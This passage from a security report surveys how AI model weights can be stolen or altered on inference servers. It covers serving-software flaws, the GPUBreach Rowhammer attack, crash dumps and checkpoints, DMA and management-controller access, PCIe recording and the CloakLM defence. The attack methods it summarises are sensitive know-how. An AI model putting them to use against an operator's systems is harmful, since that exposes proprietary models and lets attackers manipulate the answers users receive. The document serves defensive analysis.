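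The host does not have to be reachable from the internet for this attack. A cloud service that runs its customers' containers gives the attacker enough access. Anyone running GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for managing GPU software on clusters, should also check their toolkit version, because sources disagree on which GPU Operator versions are affected. Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions up to 25.3.0.

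Triton is NVIDIA's open-source program for serving models. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, one of its error messages revealed the name of a memory block that its internal components used to communicate. Triton also lets users pass data through shared memory, and it did not check whether the block they named was their own. An attacker could therefore read and change internal data, then take over the server. Wiz names model theft as a possible result but did not publish the final step. The OSV vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) confirms that version 25.07 fixed the flaw.

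The first vLLM flaw also began with an error message. According to NIST's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, vLLM responded to an invalid image with a message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target. The leaked address cut the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then use a second flaw, in a video decoder, to run code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that vLLM requires no authentication by default.

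Exploiting the other two vLLM flaws requires a malicious model from a public site such as Hugging Face. NIST reports that one flaw could let vLLM run code supplied with a model even if the user had explicitly forbidden it. NIST (2026) describes the other as a security check that an attacker could bypass. These flaws endanger secret weights only if the affected server or account can also access them, for example because a company tests public models on the same servers as its own.

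The llama.cpp flaw is in an optional component that spreads a model's work across several machines. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but only servers that run the component are exposed.

Updates fix individual flaws, sometimes months after they are reported. NVIDIA published the toolkit fix 59 days after Wiz reported the flaw, and the Triton fix after 81 days. An operator who installed vLLM 0.14.1 in February 2026 was safe from the first vLLM flaw but still had the other two. Since the serving process always has access to the weights, any later flaw that allows code execution exposes them again.

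### Another program on the same GPU

An ordinary program on the same GPU has the least access. The driver gives it a separate GPU page table with no entries for another program's memory, and the GPU hardware enforces this separation.

How well the separation works also depends on how the operator shares the GPU. By default, programs take turns, but NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets them run at the same time. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, consider MPS unsuitable for sharing a GPU between customers because it lacks the address separation of true GPU virtualization. This criticism applies mainly to older hardware, since NVIDIA GPUs from 2017 onward can give each MPS program its own address space. NVIDIA's vGPU and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) provide stronger separation. vGPU gives each virtual machine separate GPU addresses, and MIG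 divides the cores, memory and cache into parts that work like separate GPUs.

The 671 GB model needs all eight GPUs of its server, so its operator has little reason to share them with strangers. Smaller models are more likely to share a GPU, often on workstations or cheaper cloud servers. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of hardware in GPUBreach.

### GPUBreach

GPUBreach, published in May 2026, lets an ordinary program read all of a GPU's memory by changing single bits in a page table. It relies on an effect called Rowhammer, which occurs because memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Accessing one row many times rapidly can drain charge from cells in neighboring rows and flip their bits. Earlier research had used Rowhammer on a GPU to damage a model's weights and make its answers less accurate.

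Lin and colleagues attacked page tables instead. Each entry contains the number of a physical page, and flipping one bit of that number changes it by a power of two. For example, if the number changes by 4,096 and pages are 4 KB, the entry points to memory 16 MB away. The attacking program influences where the driver puts the program's page tables, so that a flipped bit makes an entry in one table point to another of those tables. The program can then edit that second table like ordinary data. In the example with physical page 7,000, the program can add the entry itself, without the kernel or the driver.

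The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. Their program needed only ordinary permission to run code on the GPU. They first spent about 21 hours searching six sections of the memory for weak cells. The search produced 34 bit flips, nine of them suitable for the attack, which then took 17 seconds on average.

The researchers tested whether the attack could expose a model by running it alongside a server with models of roughly 7 billion parameters, which took up about 16 GB. A full dump took about 1.5 minutes. If the same method worked on a data-center GPU at a similar speed, dumping the 84 GB of weights in the example would take no more than about eight minutes.

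The researchers then tried to identify the model from the dump. They calculated each layer's average, spread and share of zeros and compared these figures with those of four known models, which took about 15 minutes. All 11 variants they tested, including versions with additional training, matched their own family best, with similarity scores of 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. The margin was sometimes small, since the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2.

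Lin and colleagues identified a model but did not try to run a stolen copy of it. However, a full dump contains all the weights on that GPU, and a thief who knows the model family knows most of the architecture. The thief would then probably need mainly to find where each layer begins and undo any rearrangement of the weights.

A second experiment targeted secret keys, which stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each. The researchers fully recovered the key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. So if a server decrypts weights on the GPU, the key is not completely safe even when software erases it almost immediately. The weights themselves stay in memory for weeks, so an attacker doesn't have to time the read.

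The attack can also spread to the host. GPU page tables can point to host memory, although the IOMMU normally limits the GPU to areas the driver has set aside for it. NVIDIA's driver used some of the data in these areas without checking it. By changing that data, the researchers gained root on the host even with the IOMMU switched on. An attacker who starts as an ordinary GPU user could then read the host's memory and files as well.

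The researchers produced real bit flips on only one card, and the attack on the host worked on two other GPUs only with simulated flips. They also switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair errors. This setup is realistic because two cloud providers offered such cards with ECC off by default. ECC takes up about 6 percent of the memory and can slow these cards by up to 10 percent.

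Switching on ECC is no longer a sufficient defense for NVIDIA workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported an attack that defeats ECC on these cards and gains root on the host of an RTX A6000.

GPUBreach does not demonstrate its attack on the HBM of data-center GPUs. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security notice lists several GPU generations as possibly affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell data-center generations. They did not test whether MIG or confidential computing stops the attack. GPUBreach is a reason for concern about a model on H200 GPUs, but so far it is not a proven way to steal the weights.

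A driver update could make the attack much harder by keeping page tables away from other data. Cryptographic checks on page-table entries would stop it, according to the researchers, and checking all data from the GPU would protect the host.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

After the driver frees a program's GPU memory, another program's page table can legitimately point to that memory. If nothing has cleared it, the second program can read the old contents without attacking the page tables.

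Wang and Oswald write that GPUs historically lacked safeguards against leftover data that CPUs had. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear their local memory, a small and fast working area on the chip, between programs. A second program on the same GPU could reconstruct a chatbot's answers from the data left there. The leak exposed intermediate results but not the complete weights, which are in the much larger main memory.

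NVIDIA's current software clears main GPU memory, at least in the setup Lin and colleagues tested with a 2025 driver. Freed areas contained only zeros, and the researchers used these zeros to find where the secret keys had been. But Guo and Tomlinson warned in July 2026 that inadequately cleared GPU memory may expose data to the next customer on shared hardware. Both can be right, because whether memory is cleared depends on the accelerator, the driver and how the operator hands the GPU over.

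Memory is also cleared only when a program gives it back. Many AI programs keep blocks they no longer need to reuse them quickly, and the driver treats these blocks as still in use. Old weights can stay in these blocks until the program overwrites them or exits, and code inside the process can read them until then.

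## Crash dumps, virtual machine snapshots and process checkpoints

An attacker who reads memory directly has to do so while the weights are there. Crash dumps, virtual machine snapshots and process checkpoints remove this limit by copying memory into files, which can outlast the program, survive a restart and end up on other machines. Crashes and restarts are common enough to make this a practical concern. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts over 18 weeks, an average of 46 per day, in an NVIDIA cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 model replicas.

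The encryption policy for the original weights does not cover these files. A developer may encrypt the weight file with a key that only the serving program can request, but a memory dump has only the protection provided wherever it is saved. If the drive is unencrypted, the weights are on disk in plaintext. Even if the drive is encrypted, any account with permission to open the dump can read them.

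| Copy | What triggers it | Where it usually goes | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program core dump | A program crashes | The server's drive | The program's user account, root |
| Kernel crash dump | The operating system crashes | The server's drive or a central collection server | Root, staff who investigate crashes |
| GPU core dump | A GPU error or a user's request, if someone has enabled dumps | The program's working directory or shared storage | The program's user account, root, users of the shared storage |
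| Swap | RAM runs short | A reserved area of the server's drive | Root |
| Hibernation image | Someone hibernates the machine | A reserved area of the drive | Root |
| Virtual machine snapshot | An administrator or a backup system | The cloud provider's storage | The provider's administrators |
| Live migration | Maintenance or load balancing | Another server's RAM, over the network | Administrators of both servers |
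| Process checkpoint | An operator or scheduling software | The server's drive or network storage | Root, users of the network storage |

### Program and kernel dumps

When a program crashes, the operating system can save its memory in a core dump to help developers find the cause. By default, Linux includes the program's private memory but leaves out the unmodified parts of mapped files, so how much of the model the dump contains depends on how the program loaded it. If the 671 GB model from the earlier example is in a memory-mapped file that the operating system decrypts, the dump leaves out the weights. If the serving program decrypts them itself, the temporary block is private memory, and a crash during loading could write up to 671 GB of plaintext to the drive. An ordinary core dump does not include GPU memory.

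If the kernel itself crashes, a small second kernel can start from a reserved part of RAM and save the memory of the first. A complete dump of the example server could be 2 TB, so common Linux settings leave out free memory, the file cache and the memory of ordinary programs. This removes nearly all the weights. The dump still contains the kernel's own data, which includes the drive's encryption key if the operating system decrypts the drive. A thief who already has a copy of the encrypted weights could decrypt them with that key alone.

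### GPU core dumps

GPU core dumps are off by default, according to *CUDA-GDB*, NVIDIA's manual for its GPU debugger. Once a user enables them, an error such as an access to an invalid address triggers a dump. A separate setting lets a user trigger a dump while a program is running, and vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* uses this setting to investigate programs that have stopped responding.

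A default dump includes global memory, NVIDIA's name for the main GPU memory that programs use, which holds the weights. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* describes the default as every memory region the dump can access. In *CUDA Core Dump*, an article on the vLLM project's blog, Kaichao You (2025) puts the size at hundreds of gigabytes for large models. In the example, a dump of all eight GPUs could exceed 1 TB and would contain all the weights. If each GPU has its own process and only one process fails, the dump may contain only that GPU's shard.

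Developers can exclude global memory and the small on-chip working areas from a dump, or record the error without writing a dump file. NVIDIA's two documents describe the global memory option differently. The debugger manual states that it leaves out global memory, while the other document refers to global data "that does not belong to any context", a context being a program's session on the GPU. The weights belong to a context, so the second description, read literally, would not cover them. The manual is probably right, because You recommends this option to avoid enormous files. An operator can check by making a test dump and looking at its size.

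Developers usually lose little by excluding the weights, because the smaller dump still shows where the faulty code is. The vLLM developers used this method to find an error affecting the GLM-4.5V model. Full memory contents are more useful for errors that produce wrong numbers without a crash.

By default, a GPU dump also triggers an ordinary core dump of the program's RAM. This second file usually goes to a different directory, and the GPU exclusions don't apply to it, so an engineer who has excluded global memory may still save weights or keys from RAM. Kaichao You found that these extra dumps contain little useful information, which is a good reason to turn them off.

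Because a container's own files may disappear after a crash, You also suggests saving GPU dumps to persistent storage. That helps with debugging but may put the dump on storage that more people can access. Anyone who obtains the file can open it on a computer without a GPU.

In production, GPU dumps should be rare, because the error checks slow the GPU down and You advises against leaving them on. The greater risk is probably that an engineer enables full dumps to debug a server that holds the real weights.

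### Swap and hibernation

When RAM runs short, Linux can move rarely used pages of a program's memory to a swap area on the drive. These pages can include parts of a temporary block of decrypted weights, or a key in the serving program's memory. The cached weight file does not go to swap, because the kernel can read its unmodified pages from the original file again. GPU memory and the staging buffers, which must stay at fixed addresses, do not go to swap either.

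Encrypting only the directory with the weight file leaves swap unprotected. Full-drive encryption protects swap if the swap area is included, and Linux can also encrypt swap with a random key that it discards at shutdown. Unencrypted pages can remain on the drive after a restart until something overwrites them.

Hibernation saves the contents of RAM to the drive and turns the machine off. The saved image can include the file cache and encryption keys, and the GPU driver may first copy GPU memory into RAM to preserve it. Physical servers rarely hibernate, but some cloud providers offer hibernation for virtual machines. The image has to survive the shutdown, so a random key that is lost when the power goes off cannot protect it.

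### Virtual machine snapshots and live migration

A virtual machine snapshot may include only the virtual drive, or both the drive and the memory. If it includes memory, the hypervisor saves everything in the machine's RAM, including any decrypted weights and keys, so the customer's own drive encryption does not protect them. The provider may encrypt the snapshot, but often with a key that its own systems control.

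Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another server. The hypervisor copies the memory over the network, resends any pages that change during the copy, and then briefly pauses the machine to transfer the rest. A 100-gigabit connection carries 12.5 GB per second, so 671 GB of cached weights would take about 54 seconds to copy. The transfer does not have to create a file, but it sends memory over the network in plaintext unless the operator encrypts the migration traffic. An encrypted connection between the customer and the virtual machine does not cover this traffic.

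Whether the copy includes GPU memory depends on how the virtual machine uses the GPU. Hypervisors often cannot save or migrate a machine that directly controls a whole physical GPU. NVIDIA's vGPU software supports saving and migration on some platforms, and the copy then includes the machine's share of GPU memory.

These features also give access to people who cannot log in to the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even when a provider bars its staff from logging in, administrators may still have an interface for duplicating machines or changing their security settings. They suggest restricting access to that interface too. Insecure backups of the weights can also defeat the protection of a confidential inference system.

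### Process checkpoints with GPU state

CRIU, an open-source tool for Linux, has long created process checkpoints of programs on the main processor. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, extended it to GPUs. On NVIDIA hardware, the tool works in three steps:

1. The driver blocks new GPU operations and waits for current ones to finish.
2. It copies the GPU's contents into RAM and releases the GPU.
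3. CRIU saves the program's memory, which now includes the GPU data, to files.

On AMD hardware, the tool saves the GPU data directly to files. In both cases, CRIU does not encrypt the files itself.

Stoyanov and colleagues tested the method on training jobs. For Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, the checkpoint was about 56 GB, 97 percent of it from GPU memory. Saving it took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39. At the same speed, saving 671 GB would take about 15 minutes. A checkpoint's size doesn't reliably indicate the model's size, because the checkpoint includes everything else in memory. A training job for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, produced a checkpoint of about 10 GB on one A100 and 41 GB on four.

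Checkpointing large models spread over several GPUs was harder. In April 2026, *Foundry*, a paper on starting models quickly, noted that NVIDIA's driver could not checkpoint memory shared between processes, so the feature did not directly work for these models. By September, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues had software that worked around this by removing the connections between the GPUs before saving and rebuilding them afterwards.

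One system uses process checkpoints to avoid slow start-ups. It starts a serving program, saves it once before it accepts requests, and reuses the saved files after a failure. The files contain no user data, but they do contain the model weights unless the operator keeps those elsewhere. For the largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weights took up 124 GiB on each of eight GPUs, or about 1 TB in total. The checkpoints were stored on a network file system, so they were not confined to the server running the model.

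The system can also leave the weights out. As in LMSYS's system, a separate process then holds them in GPU memory, and the serving program disconnects from that memory before the checkpoint. Restoring takes much less time as a result:

| Method (vLLM on eight GPUs) | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Normal restart, files already in the cache | 106.4 s | 156.5 s |
| Checkpoint that includes the weights | 40.5 s | 189.7 s |
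| Checkpoint without weights, weights reloaded from storage | 21.9 s | 50.0 s |
| Checkpoint without weights, weights still in GPU memory | 16.6 s | 25.7 s |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, restoring a process checkpoint that included the weights was slower than a normal restart. Operators of large models therefore have a performance reason to leave the weights out, which also keeps a lasting plaintext copy out of storage.

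Smaller programs restore in seconds even with all their data. *LooseLeaf* (2026), a paper on interactive programming notebooks, estimates a median restore time of 4.38 seconds with CRIU and NVIDIA's checkpoint tool and 2.50 seconds with GCR, a newer system. At these speeds, cloud platforms have good reason to save idle sessions routinely, including those that contain a small proprietary model.

### The Storm-0558 case

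The best-known case linking a crash dump to a stolen secret concerns a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, though nobody has confirmed that a crash dump was involved. In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, believed to be linked to the Chinese government, used the key to forge login tokens and break into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

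Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 6, 2023) reported that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and a software error left the key in the crash dump. Staff moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, and scans failed to detect the key. The attackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could prove the theft, but called this the most probable route.

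The company corrected the account on March 12, 2024, adding that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought that operational errors had most likely let the key leave the secure environment and that the attackers had then found it in the debugging environment. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft, which had investigated 46 hypotheses, did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had told the board in November 2023 that the September post was inaccurate, but corrected the post only after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

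Microsoft acknowledged that its rules had not prohibited moving crash dumps out of the secure environment, and it found limits in the tools meant to detect secrets in them. The case involved no model weights, and it does not prove that anyone stole a key from a dump. However, an AI company with similar rules could move its weights or keys to a less secure network with no attacker involved. Tools that search for passwords and keys would probably not recognize weights either, although the file's size might attract attention.

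### How much protection size gives

A dump of a large model is hard to create unnoticed. Writing the full 1,128 GB of GPU memory in the example takes almost two minutes at 10 GB per second and about 19 minutes at 1 GB per second. The program can appear frozen while it writes a GPU dump, and the drive needs more than 1 TB of free space. A thief still has to get the weights out of the data center, where an egress limit could slow or reveal the transfer.

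Size protects the weights much less if the dump already exists for a legitimate reason. The thief doesn't have to interrupt the service and can copy the file slowly, in pieces. A backup system might even copy it to a less closely guarded network automatically. Smaller models are easy to move anyway. Llama-3-8B, for example, takes up 16 GB and fits on a USB stick.

A key's size does almost nothing to protect it from theft, because a thief who can search a kernel dump on the server needs to take only 32 bytes.

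### Controls for dump files

The most reliable control is to keep weights and keys out of the files. On production servers, operators can turn off core dumps, or exclude GPU memory from them and disable the accompanying dump of RAM. Linux also lets a program exclude parts of its memory from core dumps and lock parts so that they aren't swapped to disk, which is useful for keys and temporary blocks of decrypted weights. Locking does not keep memory out of a hibernation image or a virtual machine snapshot, so operators have to restrict those separately.

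GPU dump settings in place before a program starts override the program's own choices. Operators can use these settings to enforce the exclusions, but anyone who can change them can also enable full dumps, so changes are worth monitoring. Operators can test the whole setup by loading a model with recognizable dummy weights, causing a crash and searching the resulting files for those weights.

Confidential computing also restricts debugging. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) says that confidential mode blocks developer tools. According to the debugger manual, GPU core dumps work in that mode only with a special developer setting. Attestation should therefore confirm that this setting is off before the server receives the weights.

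If developers need full dumps, the server should encrypt them before they reach the drive. NVIDIA's software can send a GPU dump directly to another program, which could encrypt it. With public-key encryption, the server needs only the public key and the debugging team keeps the private key, so someone who later takes over the server cannot read old dumps. For snapshots and checkpoints that contain weights, access to the decryption key should be as limited as it is for the original weight file.

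Operators should delete crash dumps as soon as the investigation ends and exclude them from routine backups. Deleting a file does not immediately erase its contents from a solid-state drive, but if each dump is encrypted with its own key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Checkpoints for fast start-up have to remain available for as long as the operator uses that version of the program, so leaving the weights out of them is a better solution than short retention.

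Access to dumps should also be separate from access to ordinary logs, because an engineer who needs an error message does not need a file containing the model. Microsoft now prohibits staff from moving crash dumps out of production, so engineers have to examine the dumps there. Software that creates checkpoints needs similar restrictions. In the system by Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, a privileged program on each server enters the serving program's container to save its memory, so an attacker who took over the privileged program could probably copy the weights of any model on the server.

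## Reads by other devices and over the links between chips

Network cards, drives and GPUs constantly read a server's memory through direct memory access (DMA), and the page tables that separate one program from another do not apply to these devices. A compromised device may therefore be able to copy the weights even if every program on the server is secure. An attacker with physical access can also record the data as it passes between chips.

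### How a device reads memory

When a program sends data over the network, DMA usually works like this:

1. The driver puts the data in RAM and gives the network card its address and length.
2. The card sends a read request over PCIe. The request contains the card's ID, the address, the length and a tag, which is a number that identifies the request.
3. The server's memory controller returns the data in packets with the same tag.
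4. The card sends the data out and tells the processor that it has finished.

The card's firmware, its built-in software, fills in the address. It normally uses the one from the driver, but an attacker who has replaced the firmware can choose any address. Suppose again that physical page 7,000 holds some of the weights. If the card requests that page and nothing checks the request, the memory controller returns the plaintext. Security software that watches for suspicious programs won't detect the read, because no program on the processor takes part in steps 2 and 3.

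A network card can also send data out of the server. Over a 400-gigabit connection, which carries 50 GB per second, it could send the 671 GB in the example server's file cache in about 13 seconds. This traffic would bypass the host's own firewall, so only equipment elsewhere on the network could stop it, for example by enforcing an egress limit.

Other devices may be able to read the copy of the weights in GPU memory too, because data-center GPUs can make their memory available at PCIe addresses.

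Guo and Tomlinson list network cards, GPUs and storage controllers among the components whose firmware runs with high privileges below the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall and even a drive replacement. It may also be there from the start, since the NIST draft warns that states and other attackers target AI hardware in the supply chain to install backdoors.

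### What the IOMMU checks

The IOMMU gives devices their own page tables. For example, the kernel might prepare a network buffer in physical page 3,200 and add an entry that maps the network card's page 50 to it. When the card requests page 50, the IOMMU uses the device ID in the request to find the card's table and translates the address to page 3,200. If the card requests page 7,000, which has no entry in the table, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports an error.

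This works only if the operator has switched the IOMMU on and set it to translate addresses. For speed, some operators choose a pass-through mode in which the device's page 7,000 is physical page 7,000. A device in this mode can usually reach all of the server's RAM, much as if the IOMMU were off.

Even with translation on, a device may be able to read more than it needs. The smallest unit the IOMMU can map is usually a 4 KB page, so a card with a 1 KB buffer can also read the other 3 KB on that page. To save time, Linux can wait a few milliseconds before it clears old translations from the IOMMU's cache. Until then, a device can still read a page that the kernel may already have given to another program.

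A PCIe switch shared by several devices may also pass requests directly from one device to another, bypassing the IOMMU. Linux groups devices that it cannot isolate from each other and assigns the whole group to a single virtual machine. This protects other virtual machines, but a compromised network card could still read the memory of a GPU in its own group. Many switches have a setting that sends all requests through the IOMMU, but this slows transfers between devices.

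The IOMMU also has to let each device read the data it works with. A network card that sends weights to other servers has table entries for those weights, and malicious firmware on the card can use those entries to read them. Some devices are allowed to translate addresses themselves and mark their requests as already translated, and the IOMMU accepts these requests with little or no further checking. Because the kernel or hypervisor writes the tables, the IOMMU gives no protection against an attacker who controls either one.

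### Remote DMA and direct transfers to GPUs

Remote DMA (RDMA) lets one server read or write another server's memory without involving the other server's processor. A program on the target server first registers a region of memory with its network card and receives an access key. It gives the address and the key to the requesting server, whose network card includes both in its requests. The target server's card checks the key and carries out the transfer.

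The access key works like a password but doesn't encrypt anything. Ordinary RDMA sends it across the network in plaintext together with the data. Someone who can read and insert packets on that network may be able to reuse the key while the region is registered. Jain and colleagues also warn that badly separated RDMA regions could let one cloud customer reach another's memory.

AI companies can't easily do without RDMA. Guo and Tomlinson explain that GPUs have to exchange gradients, weight updates and checkpoints, and that in some data centers they do so across tens of thousands of accelerators. For the fastest transfers, such as fabric-lib's weight updates, the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly.

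Direct transfer removes the plaintext copy in RAM but gives the network card access to the copy in GPU memory. It works best when requests go straight from the card to the GPU, so operators who don't share their servers with strangers often use pass-through mode and let the PCIe switch connect the two devices. As a result, the servers that move weights fastest may have the weakest checks on which devices can read them.

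### The management controller

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to monitor the server, switch it on and off, and repair it remotely. The BMC has its own processor, software and network connection, and it keeps working when the main operating system is off. NVIDIA says its DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs too.

According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can change the server's startup settings, install firmware updates and control how the server boots. An attacker who takes over the BMC could therefore switch off the IOMMU or start a modified operating system, which could read the weights once the serving program has loaded them. Either step requires a restart, but the example server restarts once a month anyway.

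A BMC may also be able to read the weights without a restart. Many BMCs connect to the host over PCIe to provide its basic display, and can use DMA. *BlackHat2026 LightsOut* (2026), a conference presentation on BMC security, lists a 2019 project by Nicolas Looss that read a host's RAM from the BMC. Management networks are often much slower than the network between GPUs. At 1 gigabit per second, copying 671 GB would take about an hour and a half, assuming the BMC could read memory that fast.

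Researchers have found many flaws in BMCs that attackers could use. The same presentation credits two NVIDIA researchers with finding 18 bugs in 2023. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from manufacturers including HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and Huawei. Scans found about 86,000 BMCs of all kinds of servers exposed to the internet. A well-run AI data center should keep its BMCs on a separate network, but an attacker who gets into that network could reach many servers at once. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, that let attackers bypass its login or gain higher privileges.

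On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which researchers remotely changed a model's weights from below the operating system. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes it as a joint project with NVIDIA. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), one change made the model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another made it advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

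Checking the weight file does not prevent this. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), explains that a privileged component can change the weights in host or GPU memory after the usual checks. The BMC is only one candidate. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), compromising any one of many hardware components could be enough.

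The researchers changed weights but did not steal them. A component that can write to memory can often read it too, so the demonstration is good evidence that attackers can reach loaded weights from below the operating system. It is weaker evidence that they could steal a large model, because changing a model's answers may require only a little new data, while stealing the model requires moving hundreds of gigabytes out of the building. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. This is compatible with Eclypsium's result if the protections were off or incomplete, as they may be on servers set up for speed.

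### Hermes and the recording of PCIe traffic

An attacker with physical access can steal a model without taking over a device. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that recording the traffic between a host and its GPU can be enough to rebuild a neural network completely. The paper considers devices sold with a secret model inside. Disk encryption and a trusted execution environment protect the model on the host, but the weights cross the PCIe link to the GPU in plaintext, where a buyer who opens the device can record them.

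The researchers placed a commercial PCIe protocol analyzer, which engineers use to debug hardware, between the host and the GPU. They tested three image-recognition networks (VGG, ResNet and a small one for handwritten digits) on three NVIDIA consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

The hardest part was interpreting the recording. Processing a single image produced millions of packets, often out of order, and only 1 to 2 percent of them were useful. The traffic also did not directly show each layer's type, so the researchers had run other models beforehand and built a database linking the small programs a GPU runs to the types of layers they calculate. With this database, they rebuilt each secret model in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies had the same weights as the originals and the same accuracy on 10,000 test images.

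Hermes is now mainly of historical interest, because the cards and models it used are old and small. A language model would involve far more data, but on an ordinary server its weights would still cross the link in plaintext. In the example, each of the eight links carries about 84 GB during loading, or about 164 million packets at the largest size that Zhu and colleagues describe (512 bytes of data). The thief would need a recorder running on each link when the model loads. Operators who move idle models to RAM and back give the thief more opportunities, because the weights cross the link again each time.

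### NVLink and the links that are now encrypted

One GPU can read another's memory over NVLink if the driver has set up its page table to allow it. Jain and colleagues count a hostile GPU on the same network of links as a possible attacker, but they did not test this attack. They cite *ReDMArk* (2021) for it, which, judging by its title, is about bypassing RDMA's security mechanisms.

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) showed a more limited leak in *NVBleed*. Other users of a shared NVLink could measure how much data was passing over it, and when, from small delays in their own transfers and from counters that NVIDIA provides for performance testing. The researchers used these patterns to identify, with about 98 percent accuracy, which of 18 programs was running. This might help a thief learn what kind of model a server runs, but it does not reveal the weights. The tests covered two older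 GPUs, the P100 and the V100.

They also used the delays to send data secretly between two GPUs at about 70.6 kilobits per second. An attacker would need a program on each GPU, and the sending program would already need access to the secret. At that speed, the 671 GB model would take almost two and a half years to send, and a 32-byte key would take less than 4 milliseconds.

Newer GPUs can encrypt some of these links as part of confidential computing. The table follows Jain and colleagues' description of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs:

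| Link | When weights cross it | Encrypted on an ordinary server? | Encrypted with confidential computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe between host and GPU | Loading, and waking an idle model | No | Yes |
| NVLink between GPUs | Copying weights from one GPU to another | No | Yes, within one protected group of GPUs |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers | Weight updates, and loading from network storage | Only if the operator adds encryption | No, the operator still has to add it |

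Support can differ between GPU generations and server configurations, so operators should check NVLink separately. Jain and colleagues also write that most inference servers run without confidential computing. On these servers, the link that Hermes recorded is still unencrypted.

### CloakLM and shuffled memory

CloakLM, a system Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to make stolen memory hard to use. It leaves the weights in plaintext but scatters them, so a thief gets them in the wrong order. The GPU's page table records where everything is, so the serving program works as before.

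The system combines three measures:

- It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer match their order in the model.
- It scatters each layer across random physical pages of 2 MB, and can reshuffle them while the model is running.
- It fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory over it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on L40S cards, data-center GPUs with about 48 GB of GDDR memory, using Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. To test the shuffling, they dumped the GPU's memory and tried to reassemble the model. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and had at least one input with its correct output. The attack grouped neighboring pages into segments and tried different orders until the rebuilt model gave the correct output.

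Without CloakLM, this worked within about eight hours for portions of up to 11 GB, or 16 Llama layers. With CloakLM, even 64 MB was infeasible in that time. The difference comes from the number of pieces to put in order. Before shuffling, more than 90 percent of the model's memory was in unbroken stretches, so there were few pieces. Ten pieces have about 3.6 million possible orders, and an attacker who tests 126 per second can try them all in eight hours. After shuffling, less than 3 percent of the memory was unbroken. A 64 MB portion then consists of about 32 separate pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

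Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model's answers when done once at the start. The extra PCIe traffic lengthened loading by 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for the largest. It also increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which matters little if the weights stay in memory for a month.

The test of PCIe recording was less realistic. The researchers had no recording hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and generated the traffic that a recorder would have captured. They also used a small image classifier with two possible answers instead of a language model. The rebuilt classifier was right about 90 percent of the time without CloakLM and about 50 percent with shuffled addresses, which is no better than guessing.

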